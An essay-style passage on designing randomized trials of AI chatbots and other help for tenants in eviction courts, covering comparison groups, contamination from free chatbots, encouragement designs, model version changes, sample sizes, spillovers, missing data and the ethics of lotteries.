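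A trial can provide both figures by using two lotteries. According to the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz 2026), another 16,274 households received no postcard, so the researchers can also estimate the mailing's effect. In an eviction trial, one lottery at filing could decide which tenants get a link on their summons, and another could decide which version of the website opens when someone follows it.

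The registration also shows how slow delivery can weaken a trial. Homeowners had one month to appeal, and the researchers expected the postcards to arrive about halfway through it, when many people would already have filed. In a California eviction case, if the offer arrives a week late, half the time for filing an answer has passed. Printing the offer on the court papers is safer.

### What each group receives

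The comparison group usually gets the court's normal information, meaning the summons, the website and whatever the clerk can explain. Other groups could get a static guide with plain instructions, a suggestion to use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a purpose-built tool that uses the court's own rules and forms. The most expensive option is the same tool with a person, such as a paralegal, who checks its answers and takes over when a case gets complicated.

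Each pairing answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Static guide or usual information | Would clearer instructions be enough? |
| General chatbot or usual information | Should the court encourage people to use chatbots they can already get? |
| Purpose-built tool or usual information | Would launching the tool improve on what people do now? |
| Purpose-built tool or static guide | Does a conversation help more than the same content on a page? |
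| Purpose-built tool or general chatbot | Is it worth building and maintaining a special tool? |
| Tool with a person or tool alone | Does the person add enough to justify the hours? |

The Dallas trial compared a chatbot with a good static guide, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing. In such a comparison, the only difference between the two groups should be that one can converse with a chatbot. If the chatbot group also gets deadline reminders and the guide group doesn't, the reminders may account for the whole difference in results.

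A static guide may be harmful. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes a study in which Arizona tenants got a link to a website with their case information, possible defenses, text reminders and automatically completed answers. The website had no overall effect on attendance or case outcomes, but Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive a writ of restitution, the order that removes a tenant. The researchers suspected that some tenants resisted when they would otherwise have paid or settled, and that landlords retaliated.

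The coalition campaigns for free lawyers, and a bad result in one subgroup can be due to chance. But if a guide is harmful, a chatbot could do better than the guide and still be no better than nothing. If the evaluator can afford three groups, I'd compare usual information, a static guide and the purpose-built tool. I'd include the guide because a court can print one for almost nothing and any errors in it are the same for every reader.

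Random assignment is harder to defend as fair when the help comes from software rather than a lawyer. A legal aid office that has to turn people away can say that a lottery is the fairest way to ration its time, but a court could give a chatbot to everyone, so the justification for withholding it has to be that nobody knows yet whether it helps. The rationing argument still applies to the group that gets help from a person, since that person's hours are limited.

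A small pilot is worth running before planning a trial with thousands of people, because it can show how many people the staff can recruit and how many will later answer surveys. Greiner and Griffin (2020), in *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court*, registered a pilot with those two main outcomes for 50 tenants at an Albuquerque courthouse. An app on site assigned the tenants to full representation, brief advice before the hearing or written information. This design can't include tenants who never come to the courthouse.

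*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard sentence for reporting a result that requires the evaluator to name the comparison. For Dallas, it might read: "Among households that responded to a postcard, adding a chatbot to an information website raised the share that filed their own appeal by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 17), compared with the same website without the chatbot." This result doesn't show whether households saved money, because an appeal saves money only if it succeeds.

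### The comparison group will use chatbots too

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret if people in the comparison group use a chatbot on their own. To find out how common this is, the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that, of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3 percent) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64.

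AI use in a new field trial in a court will probably be higher than 16 percent. The survey asked about disputes of any kind, including faulty goods and quarrels with neighbors, and some dated back to early 2024. People who take formal steps on their own may also use AI more. In a Texas survey, 40 percent of homeowners who had appealed their property tax without an agent had used a general AI tool, according to a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*. On the other hand, JUSTICE recruited people through an online panel, which leaves out those who are rarely online.

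A group that gets help from a person will still include people who use AI. Chatbot users in the survey used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6 percent of them had relied on AI alone. They were more likely than the others to have contacted an advice service, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9 percent, compared with 44.6 percent). The chatbot may have replaced the solicitor, or people who couldn't afford a solicitor may have turned to the chatbot. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that advice services are struggling with the AI-written documents people bring them.

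Suppose that using a chatbot makes a tenant 12 percentage points more likely to file an answer, and that 60 percent of the group offered one use it. The effect of the offer then depends on what the other group does:

| Comparison group using a chatbot | Difference in use | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 points | 7.2 points |
| 16% | 44 points | 5.3 points |
| 35% | 25 points | 3.0 points |
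| 50% | 10 points | 1.2 points |

The chatbot is equally helpful in every row, but an evaluator who didn't measure contamination would conclude from the first row that it is good and from the last row that it is nearly useless.

Researchers can prevent some contamination. A one-time code tied to the case number can keep the comparison group out of a purpose-built tool. People who live together should be in the same group. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026), a Philadelphia trial of text messages about eviction hearings, assigns whole filings instead of individual tenants because someone who gets a message will probably mention it to the other people on the lease. The invitation should describe "a study of information for tenants," which is as accurate as "a study of AI legal help" but doesn't draw the comparison group's attention to chatbots.

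Nobody can keep tenants from using free chatbots, and asking them not to would probably make the comparison worse. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they had chosen, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated AI's benefit. A tenant about to lose her home has a much stronger reason than these developers to ignore a ban on AI.

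The evaluator also has to measure AI use in both groups. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment that found signs of AI use in the group meant to work without it. There were direct signs, such as pieces of a chat, for 6 percent of participants and suspicious jumps in word count for another 7 percent. An eviction answer is often a form with checkboxes, so it may not contain any such signs. The evaluator therefore has to ask both groups, preferably after the deadline so that the question doesn't give anyone the idea, and should list chatbots alongside other sources of help such as relatives, clerks and websites. Chat logs will be less useful, because only 77 of JUSTICE's 233 users shared any conversations, and they chose which ones.

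### Randomizing a prompt

If a court wants to know whether its own tool would improve outcomes when free chatbots are already widely available, the comparison group should be using those chatbots, so contamination isn't a flaw. Measuring the effect of the chatbots themselves requires an encouragement design. Everyone remains free to use any chatbot, and the lottery determines only who receives encouragement to use one, such as a letter recommending it.

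Suppose that 60 percent of the tenants who get the letter use a chatbot, compared with 35 percent of the others, and that the letter raises the share who file an answer by 3 percentage points. Then:

**Effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use = 3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.35) = 12 percentage points**

This is the same calculation as in the lawyer trials. The letter changed whether 25 of every 100 tenants used a chatbot, and the result applies only to them. The effect could be quite different for the 35 who would have used a chatbot anyway, or for the 40 who didn't use one even with the letter.

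The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who got the letter, and one tenant's letter didn't affect another tenant's case.
- The letter affected results only by getting people to use a chatbot.
- The letter didn't put anyone off using one.
- "Using a chatbot" means the same thing in both groups.

The most likely problem is that the letter also works as a reminder. If the reminder alone adds one point, chatbot use accounts for only two of the three points, and the true effect is 2 ÷ 0.25, or 8 points instead of 12. The evaluator can avoid this by sending the comparison group the same letter on the same day without the recommendation. It's also better to leave out clever sample questions, since these could help tenants who were already using a chatbot get better answers.

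When people offered an AI tool use it only slightly more than the comparison group, any bias in the estimated effect of the offer becomes a much larger bias in the estimated effect of use. In the trial reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17.1 percent of patients offered a chatbot used it, so the estimated effects of use, and any bias in them, were about five times as large as those of the offer.

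### When the two groups use different tools

Now suppose the letter recommends the court's own tool instead of chatbots in general. The overall rates of AI use are still 60 and 35 percent, and the effect of the offer is still 3 points, but the groups use different things:

| Out of every 100 tenants | Court's tool | ChatGPT | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the letter | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Did not get it | 0 | 35 | 65 |

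The court's tool drew in 25 people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT and 25 who would have used neither tool. Suppose it makes the first group 2 percentage points more likely to file an answer and the second group 10 points more likely. That produces 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 extra answers.

Dividing by the 25-point difference in AI use gives 12 points again, but this time that is wrong because nobody gained more than 10. The calculation assumes nothing changed for the 25 people who switched from ChatGPT, so it adds their gains to those of the people who started using AI.

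Dividing by the 50-point difference in use of the court's tool gives 6 points. This is the tool's average effect on the people who took it up, compared with whatever each of them would have used otherwise. It differs from the effect compared with no help (10 points) or with ChatGPT (2 points).

Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found this problem in a trial of Head Start, the American preschool program for poor families. The trial's disappointing effects on test scores had led many people to conclude that the program didn't work. But about a third of the children who enrolled because of the offer would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Kline and Walters estimated that Head Start greatly helped children who would otherwise have stayed at home, but did very little for those who would have gone to another preschool.

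They don't consider the mixed average a mistake. If the program expands and attracts the same mix of children, the expansion will have that average effect, provided the other preschools have room for anyone who wants a place. The same argument supports using the 6 points to decide whether to launch the court's tool, since anyone can use ChatGPT. But the mix can change quickly. If the number of people who would have used ChatGPT rises from 25 to 40 out of 50, the average falls to 3.6 points, even though neither tool has changed.

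The evaluator can estimate the mix by dividing the fall in ChatGPT use by the rise in use of the court's tool, here 25 ÷ 50, or half. This works if the letter moved people only toward the court's tool. With only two groups, the evaluator can't separate the 10 points from the 2 without further assumptions. A third group with a letter recommending ChatGPT would at least let the evaluator compare the two recommendations directly.

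### When the model changes during the trial

A trial can take a year, and the company behind the model may replace it several times during that year. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* points out that in a chat window, the model can change while its name stays the same. If the tool improves partway through the trial, the result averages the effects of two tools, and the earlier one is no longer available.

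*Principles and Guidelines* recommends pinning the model, or keeping the same version throughout the trial. Developers can often do this by requesting a dated version or by running an open model on their own computers. Pinning makes the result easy to interpret, but the result may be out of date when it is published. Researchers also can't pin the models used by the general chatbot group or the comparison group. If free chatbots improve during the trial while the court's tool stays the same, the tool's measured effect will shrink even though the tool is no worse.

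*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the technology, which changes quickly, from what the tool does for its users, which may stay much the same. By that argument, a trial of a tool that asks users how their legal papers arrived and then gives the deadline would still be informative after its model changes. I think this is reasonable only if someone has checked that the new model does the job equally well.

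Instead of pinning one version, the evaluator can treat each major version as a separate group. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes medical trials that add new versions and retire old ones under a single plan. When a new version arrives, the evaluator could randomly assign new tenants to the old version, the new one or no tool. Tenants given the new version should be compared only with tenants who entered the lottery during the same weeks. Otherwise, if a rent fund closes around the time of the update, as happened in Memphis, the closure will make the new version look worse.

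The developers should make urgent fixes, such as correcting a wrong deadline, without waiting for the next version, and should log each one. The evaluator should keep all tenants in their original groups. Rerunning a fixed list of test questions each month on the tool and on the free chatbots would show how much each one's answers have changed.

The final report should give the AI version, every change to it and the reason for each change. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17 of 74 reports on medical trials gave full details of the version.

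### The Los Angeles trials

The partnership between Stanford and the Los Angeles court is the most ambitious American program of this kind. Its first trial tests the notice the court sends to every tenant in an eviction case. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a tenant who left after his ceiling collapsed, stopped paying rent and then missed the fine-print deadline for his answer. The new notice uses plainer language. Some tenants also get a link to their case documents, a link to an online tool for filling in the answer, or text-message reminders.

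Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a plan for 20,000 cases. They will compare five versions of the notice, each with and without text messages, which makes ten groups of about 2,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines the group. Because the clerk numbers cases in order of arrival, the assignment includes tenants who will never respond, and the court doesn't need to contact anyone first. A landlord's lawyer who learned the rule could work out which group a case was in, but would find it hard to choose a case's last digit. The researchers will check whether the groups had similar landlords, neighborhoods and numbers of defendants.

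The design also lets the researchers use every case to estimate the effect of text messages. They can compare all 10,000 cases that get texts with all 10,000 that don't, whichever notice the tenants received. The result is an average across the five notices, so if reminders help only with the old, confusing notice, the average could hide that.

The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, loses by default, gets a lawyer or has the case dismissed, and whether the court issues a writ that allows an eviction. About 40 percent of tenants file an answer with the current notice. If the researchers can link the data, they will also look at settlement terms, credit scores and mobile phone locations, which could reveal moves that court files don't record. The registered plan was to send the notices from April to September 2026 and finish the study by the end of 2027. The registration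 has no results yet.

None of these groups gets a chatbot, but the trial will measure how many tenants follow a link on a court notice. Anyone planning to print a chatbot link on court notices needs to know that number.

Stanford University says the team is also piloting three AI tools, and each needs a different kind of comparison. The Default Assistant is a staff tool that made law students more accurate in a laboratory study. Debtors don't have to accept it or even know about it, so low take-up isn't a concern. However, staff could contaminate the comparison, because a reviewer who learns from the software which defects to look for may start catching them without it. Randomly assigning each reviewer's cases to be checked with or without the tool could therefore understate its benefit.

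The Referral Routing tool asks people about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help. Stanford Law School describes plans for a chatbot on the court's website that people could also reach through court forms, kiosks and staff. Because people could reach it in so many ways, the court would struggle to keep a comparison group from using it, so an encouragement design would suit the trial well. The trial should measure whether people got help, because even a good referral is of little use if the office has no free appointments.

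The third tool is a new online system for settling disputes, which the team is designing with the American Arbitration Association and the company ODR.com. The Rhode Center acknowledges that many earlier systems failed to engage people or reproduced the court's barriers online. Since a settlement needs both sides, the lottery should assign cases, not individuals. The result will probably depend mainly on how many people use the system. People used the court's previous system in only about 1 percent of eviction cases. At that rate, raising the chance of a good settlement by 20 percentage points among users would raise the overall rate by only 0.2 points.

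## Sample size, spillovers and missing outcomes

To detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in an outcome that affects about half of tenants, a trial would need almost a million cases in each group. At the current rate, landlords in Los Angeles would take about 42 years to file enough cases. Evaluators can hope for a larger effect in most trials of AI help, but they should still calculate the sample size they need before promising an answer.

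### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives *n*, the number of people needed in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

p₁ is the rate the evaluator expects without the offer, and p₂ is the rate expected with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a tool with no effect has a 5 percent chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the trial has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result if the effect is as large as the evaluator assumed.

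Suppose half of all tenants default and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 45 percent. Then *n* is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,560 people in each group.

That calculation assumes a 5-point effect of the offer. If users gain 5 points but the offer persuades only some people to use a chatbot, the effect of the offer is smaller. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, half the effect needs four times the sample:

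| Extra people who use a chatbot because of the offer | Effect of the offer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 100 | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 60 in 100 | 3 points | 4,350 |
| 25 in 100 | 1.25 points | 25,000 |
| 10 in 100 | 0.5 points | 157,000 |

Trials of lawyers could be much smaller partly because people who are offered a lawyer usually accept. In the District Court trial in Massachusetts, 97 percent of the tenants offered full representation had a lawyer, compared with 11 percent of the others, according to Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's slides *Randomized Evaluation in Access To Justice* (2013). The trial had 74 people in one group and 55 in the other, so by the same formula it had 80 percent power only for effects of about 25 percentage points or more. The landlord got the home back in 35 percent of cases where the tenant was offered full representation and 62 percent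 of the other cases, a difference of 27 points.

A chatbot is unlikely to have an effect that big, and a significant result from a small trial can exaggerate a modest effect. With 200 people in each group, a difference in defaults has to reach almost 10 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any significant benefit will therefore appear to be about twice its real size or more.

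Rare harms require even larger samples. Detecting a rise in sanctions from 0.5 to 1 percent takes about 4,700 people in each group if the offer doubles the rate across the whole group that receives it. If the rate doubles only for users, and the offer raises use by 25 percentage points, the trial needs about 56,000 people in each group. Most evaluators will therefore have to combine sanctions with other serious harms, or settle for an upper limit on the sanctions rate, like the one from the rule of three.

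### Getting by with fewer people

Raising uptake does the most to reduce the sample size needed. If the offer raised use by 50 percentage points instead of 25, the trial of defaults would need about 6,300 people in each group, a quarter as many. To raise uptake, the court could put the link on the first page of the summons and let tenants open the tool without creating an account.

Another way is to have people sign up before the lottery. Greiner's earlier trials with lawyers asked people to sign a conditional agreement first. In Memphis, tenants signed only after winning. Caspi told Proof Over Precedent that signing first might have raised take-up, but he worried that some people would think they already had a lawyer and stop looking for one. A tenant who signs up for a chatbot and then loses the lottery could make the same mistake, so the message announcing the result should list other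 places to get help. Signing up first also limits the trial to people who respond to an invitation.

Courts can also pool their cases. A trial with 25,000 tenants in each group would need slightly more than a year's eviction filings in Los Angeles, but several counties together could supply enough cases sooner. Each court should run its own lottery, so the analysis compares tenants who faced the same judges and deadlines.

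Large samples are affordable only if most outcomes come from court records, because interviewing 50,000 people costs far more than downloading their case files. The Los Angeles trial of court notices uses court records. With 10,000 cases that get text messages and 10,000 that don't, it should detect a change of about 2 percentage points in the share of tenants who file an answer.

### What a pilot in Houston found out

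These calculations all depend on guesses about uptake, default rates and how many people the evaluator can recruit. A feasibility study replaces some of the guesses with measurements. Proof Over Precedent's *Can Texts Help Secure Housing and Avoid Evictions?* (2025) describes one that Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran in Houston.

The lab worked with Connective, an organization whose text service began with advice about disaster recovery after Hurricane Harvey. Subscribers answered a few questions by text about whether they were having trouble with their landlord or felt insecure in their housing. A lottery then split those who qualified and agreed to take part into two groups. One group received extra texts about tenants' rights and local legal aid, while the other continued to get Connective's usual messages.

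The pilot enrolled 101 people in nine months, one more than its target. Everyone completed the first survey, which was required to enroll, but only about 42 percent answered at six weeks and 36 percent at twelve. Participants and researchers communicated only by text. Renee Danser, who described the project on the podcast, said a full study would introduce the researchers by phone and call people who didn't respond to reminders.

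Collecting records was easier. An organization called January Advisors already gathered court files from across Texas, so the lab didn't have to search several courts for each person. The lab also got data from homelessness services, as well as address histories that showed how often people had moved.

With about 50 people in each group, the pilot could not show whether the texts helped, but its results can help plan a full trial. Of the 101 participants, 13 (about 13 percent) had a new eviction case in the nine to twelve months after they enrolled. Detecting a fall from 13 to 10 percent would take about 1,770 people in each group. Recruiting both groups at the pilot's pace would take 26 years, so a full trial would need many more text services or a much faster way to enroll people. The 13 percent is also uncertain, because with 101 participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from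 about 7 to 21 percent.

A chatbot pilot should also measure how many people open the link, how many in the comparison group use a chatbot anyway, and how often the evaluator can match a person to a court file.

### When one person's help affects someone else

Even a large trial can give the wrong answer if there are spillovers, meaning that offering the tool to some people changes what happens to those who weren't offered it. Suppose that 60 percent of tenants would avoid default if the tool didn't exist, and that 68 percent of those offered it do so.

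| What happens to the comparison group | Offered the tool | Not offered it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| Judges start checking everyone's papers more carefully | 68% | 63% | 5 points |
| Court staff spend less time on them | 68% | 57% | 11 points |

The tenants who were offered the tool gain 8 points in every row. In the second row, the trial understates the benefit because everyone else gains too. Something similar may have happened in Kansas City, where the same judges heard cases from inside and outside the area with free lawyers. In the third row, the measured benefit is largest because the tool harms everyone else. For example, clerks might spend so much time answering questions from tenants who bring a chatbot's draft that they have less time for tenants who bring nothing.

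Landlords can adapt as well. A few law firms write most of the settlements in Boston's eviction court, each on its own standard form. If one firm added a clause in which tenants give up the defense that a chatbot recommends, tenants in both groups would sign it, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

### What free lawyers did to rents

The best evidence on landlords' responses comes from New York City's program of free lawyers for tenants. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) compared rental listings on either side of borders between zip codes that joined the program at different times. Asking rents rose by $6 to $17 a month in the first year and by $22 to $38 in the second, an increase of 0.9 to 1.6 percent. They rose more where evictions had been more common.

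Collinson and colleagues found no change in the credit scores of new tenants, and so no sign that landlords had become choosier. They also found no improvement in the condition of the homes. Demolition permits and condominium conversions rose slightly, which suggests that some owners stopped renting.

A $22 rise in monthly rent matters because far more people pay rent than go to eviction court. Nationally, landlords file cases against five or six of every 100 renter households a year. If all 100 pay $22 more a month, the total is $26,400 a year, or $4,400 for each of six households in court. After counting the benefits in court and the value of protection after a loss of income, Collinson and colleagues estimated that the program left tenants worse off by nearly $12 a month per household. The benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large to reverse that conclusion.

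The $12 estimate is much less certain than the rise in asking rents, because it depends on a model of how tenants value each outcome. Asking rents may also have risen more than the rents of tenants who didn't move. But the researchers used their most conservative estimate of the increase and found broadly similar effects on rents in Connecticut, so the cost is worth taking seriously.

A chatbot might affect rents less than a lawyer does if it helps tenants apply for rental assistance, because landlords then get paid. If it mainly helps tenants stay longer without paying, landlords' costs will rise much as they do when a lawyer causes the delay. An ordinary trial could not detect any resulting rent increase, because tenants in both groups rent in the same market and would all pay it.

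### Randomizing tenants, weeks or whole courts

Spillovers within a court are a reason to randomize courts instead of people. If every tenant in a court gets the same offer, the judge's new habits count as part of the effect. The disadvantage is that cases in the same court tend to end alike, so 100 more cases from one court provide less information than 100 cases from many courts. The sample has to grow accordingly:

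**Sample needed = sample for individual tenants × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, such as a court, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. ρ is 0 if the cluster makes no difference and 1 if all its cases end the same way. With a ρ of 0.02 and an average default rate of 50 percent, a typical court's rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. The table uses a ρ of 0.02 to calculate the sample size needed to detect a fall in defaults from 50 to 45 percent.

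| What the lottery assigns | Cases in each | Tenants needed in each group | Courts or weeks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tenants | 1 | 1,560 | Not applicable |
| One courtroom for one week | 50 | 3,100 | 62 |
| A whole court | 500 | 17,100 | 35 |

Waiting for more cases from the same courts hardly helps. With a ρ of 0.02, a trial with fewer than about 31 courts in each group can't reach 80 percent power however many tenants it includes, unless the evaluator can adjust for differences between the courts. Many states would struggle to find 62 similar courts, and each would need a version of the tool with the right local rules. Ignoring the clustering would make the margin of error far too small, as seems to have happened in the Kansas City study, which had only two groups of places.

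Randomizing by week lets researchers compare each courtroom with itself, so lasting differences between courtrooms affect the result less. But what judges learn in one week can carry over to the next. If they start checking leases during a week with the tool, they may continue in a week without it, which would shrink the measured difference. Landlords who know the schedule could also time their filings around it.

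When the evaluator has enough courts, a mixed design can measure spillovers. The evaluator randomly assigns each court to offer the tool to 20 or 80 percent of its tenants, then randomly selects which tenants get the offer. If tenants without the offer do better in the 80 percent courts than in the 20 percent courts, the tool helped people who weren't offered it. In a single county, randomizing individual tenants is usually the only practical choice. The evaluator can still look for spillovers by asking clerks to log their time and by checking whether results in the comparison group shift after the trial starts.

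### Outcomes that go missing

Court records cover nearly everyone but leave out much of what happens to them. Caspi and Rafkin found court outcomes for 98 percent of their sample. Their Memphis survey covered more of what happened to tenants, but only 39 percent of those they contacted answered. Of those who answered, about 66 percent had lost their homes, including 24 percent who left under pressure without a court judgment.

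Informal moves like these can distort measures that look precise. Caspi and Rafkin estimated how many more days each tenant stayed in the home and, for lack of better data, assumed 180 days for everyone without a judgment. A tenant whose landlord pressured her into leaving after two weeks would count as having stayed for half a year. Landlords in Memphis also often settle but leave the case open, so a case with no recorded outcome may have been settled.

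Sealed files can bias the estimate when the court decides which cases to seal based on their outcomes. In a hypothetical study with 1,000 tenants in each group, the court enters judgments against 500 tenants in the comparison group and 450 in the group offered the tool. It then seals 100 of the cases tenants won in the comparison group and 150 in the other. The judgment rates in the visible files are 56 and 53 percent, rather than the true 50 and 45 percent, so the tool's effect appears to be about half its real size. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask the court for confidential access to sealed cases before the study begins. If the court refuses, its staff could count the outcomes in each group and share only the totals.

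Researchers who find no court file can't conclude that no case exists, because the landlord may have misspelled the tenant's name or sued in another court. Searching by case number avoids most of these errors, but a trial that recruits people before any lawsuit, as the Houston pilot did, has to search by name.

Sometimes the evaluator should not collect outcome data. Greiner and Pattanayak abandoned a planned trial of legal help for asylum seekers partly because the only way to learn who had applied was to give names to the immigration authorities, which might have exposed people to deportation.

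Surveys are most misleading when one group answers more than the other. Someone who got a lawyer and kept her home may be more willing to take a call than someone who got no help and is sleeping on a friend's sofa. In Memphis, response rates differed between the groups and between people with and without a judgment. Caspi and Rafkin could check how much this mattered because they had court records for nearly everyone. The survey gave almost the same effects on court outcomes as the records did. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the survey was right about informal moves, which the records don't contain. They also randomly chose some tenants for more intensive outreach, which shows whether harder-to-reach tenants have different results.

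### Using bounds to show the uncertainty

An evaluator can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data, to show how much the missing people might matter. Suppose a trial has 500 tenants in each group, and the evaluator asks them after six months whether they still have their home.

| | Offered the tool | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 400 | 350 |
| Still had their home | 240 (60% of answers) | 175 (50% of answers) |
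| Rate if everyone missing had lost their home | 48% | 35% |
| Rate if everyone missing had kept it | 68% | 65% |

Among the people who answered, the tool appears to have a benefit of 10 points. In the worst case for the tool, all its missing users lost their homes and everyone missing from the comparison group kept theirs, so the difference is 48 minus 65, or −17 points. If the reverse happened, the difference is 68 minus 35, or +33 points.

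The distance between these bounds is always the sum of the two groups' missing shares, here 20 plus 30, or 50 points. With court records for 98 percent of each group, it would be only 4 points. With a survey that reached 39 percent of each group, it would be 122 points, too wide to rule out much.

We can narrow the range further by assuming that the offer made some people more likely to answer and nobody less likely. Then 50 of the 400 people who answered in the tool group did so only because of the offer, and they have no counterparts among those who answered in the comparison group. If all 50 kept their homes, removing them leaves 190 of 350 who kept their homes, or 54 percent. If all 50 lost their homes, removing them leaves 240 of 350, or 69 percent. The benefit for people who would have answered with or without the offer is then between 4 and 19 percentage points.

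That looks much better for the tool, but the assumption may be wrong. Some users might avoid the survey because they are angry that the chatbot gave them bad advice. The bounds also leave out chance, which adds roughly 7 points of uncertainty in each direction, so even the narrower range doesn't rule out that the tool has no effect.

Greiner and Pattanayak argue that when more than a tiny amount of data is missing, the reported margin of error should reflect the extra uncertainty this creates. Roughly half the earlier studies of lawyers they found had reported at least one result without any test of statistical significance.

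### Is it fair to leave help to a lottery?

Law360 reports, in an article about a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that activists consider it unethical to randomize legal aid or bail decisions. In that trial, the same judge could get a risk score for one defendant but not for another.

Legal aid lawyers told Greiner and Pattanayak that randomizing clients felt "heartless." Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the trial doesn't cause the shortage of lawyers. Legal aid offices were already turning people away, often after a short phone call. One lawyer in a participating program said, "We can see the blood now," because a trial makes offices learn more about each person before refusing.

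Scarcity is a strong argument for a lottery when there are 300 places for 1,000 eligible people. Somebody will go without help, and a lottery is at least as fair as helping whoever calls first. But this argument doesn't address some lawyers' claim that they can pick the clients who need help most. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest testing that claim with two lotteries. The first assigns each applicant to one of two groups. In one group, lawyers choose whom to represent, and in the other, a second lottery decides. If the lawyers can tell who will benefit, clients in the group where they choose should do better overall. An evaluator could use the same design to test whether a paralegal can tell which chatbot users need help from a person.

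Lawyers may also want to put a tenant with three children ahead of one with none, because losing the home would be worse for the family with children. A trial can allow for this by screening people before the lottery. The Memphis program occasionally gave a tenant a lawyer without a lottery and left that tenant out of the study.

A court can't use scarcity to justify withholding a chatbot, so it has to justify a chatbot trial by uncertainty about whether the tool helps. Rafkin pointed out on Proof Over Precedent that even the benefit of lawyers was uncertain before the Memphis trial.

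This argument applies only to the part of the help that is in doubt. Everyone should get the deadline and the court's address, because no trial is needed to show that tenants should know them. The argument also gets weaker as evidence comes in, which is one reason to have rules for stopping a trial early. Promising the comparison group the tool afterwards does little for tenants facing eviction, because their cases will usually be over by then. If a court has already decided to launch a tool everywhere, it can still choose at random which courthouses get it first.

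The alternative to a trial is often giving everyone an untested tool. According to Above the Law, Steven Eppler-Epstein, who ran Connecticut Legal Services, argued that legal aid groups should support randomized research because it would improve their services and show the public that they were willing to question themselves. His argument applies at least as strongly to courts and companies that publish chatbots, since a tool with a hidden flaw can harm many more people than one careless lawyer.

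### Changes that a trial of individual cases misses

In *Expanding the Empirical Study of Access to Justice*, Albiston and Sandefur (2013) criticize research on the outcomes of individual cases as too narrow. They argue that it leaves out the many legal problems that never reach a court and the ways institutions favor the stronger side. They want researchers to study which services people need, as well as how well existing ones perform.

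Greiner and Pattanayak largely agree about the limits. They call the inability to measure systemic change by far the most important drawback of studying cases one at a time, and their trial of unemployment appeals had this problem. Massachusetts used to reduce some claimants' benefits indefinitely after they lost a part-time job through their own fault. One of the 78 people offered representation challenged this, and the agency agreed to end the reduction on the date a seasonal job would have finished anyway. The new rule helped later claimants who had never met the students, but the trial could record only the result of that one case.

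They still think trials are worth running. If a trial shows that representing people one by one does little for them, an office that wants to change the rules might achieve more by choosing a few test cases. This is a reasonable argument for a legal aid office deciding how to use its lawyers' time, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a trial that begins with a court filing excludes tenants who moved out after the first threatening letter.

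Some system-wide changes can themselves be randomized. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue in *Randomizing Law* that governments should use randomized trials to test laws and regulations. A state could randomly choose which courts must reject an eviction lawsuit without a lease attached, and see whether a chatbot helps more in those courts. The effective sample size would again depend mostly on the number of courts. For rents and other citywide effects, comparisons like the one in New York will usually be more practical.

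### What to register before the first case

Registering a trial means publishing its plan, with a date, before anyone knows the results. This stops the evaluator from searching through 20 outcomes for one that improved. It also forces a choice about what matters most. With five main outcomes and a stricter significance level of 1 percent for each, the sample has to be almost half as large again. A registration for a trial of AI legal help should include:

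- The rules for who can take part, when the lottery happens and what it assigns, whether tenants, weeks or courts.
- What each group receives, which version of the AI the trial will use and how the evaluator will measure chatbot use in both groups.
- One main outcome, or very few, with the date for measuring each. "An eviction judgment within 180 days of filing" leaves less room for choice than "housing stability."
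- The sample size, with the assumed default rate, uptake and ρ behind it, and what the evaluator will do if recruitment falls short.
- The groups of people and periods that the evaluator will analyze separately.
- The harms, the weights for net benefit and the rules for stopping.
- How the analysis will treat sealed files, people without a matching record and unanswered surveys, including which bounds it will report.
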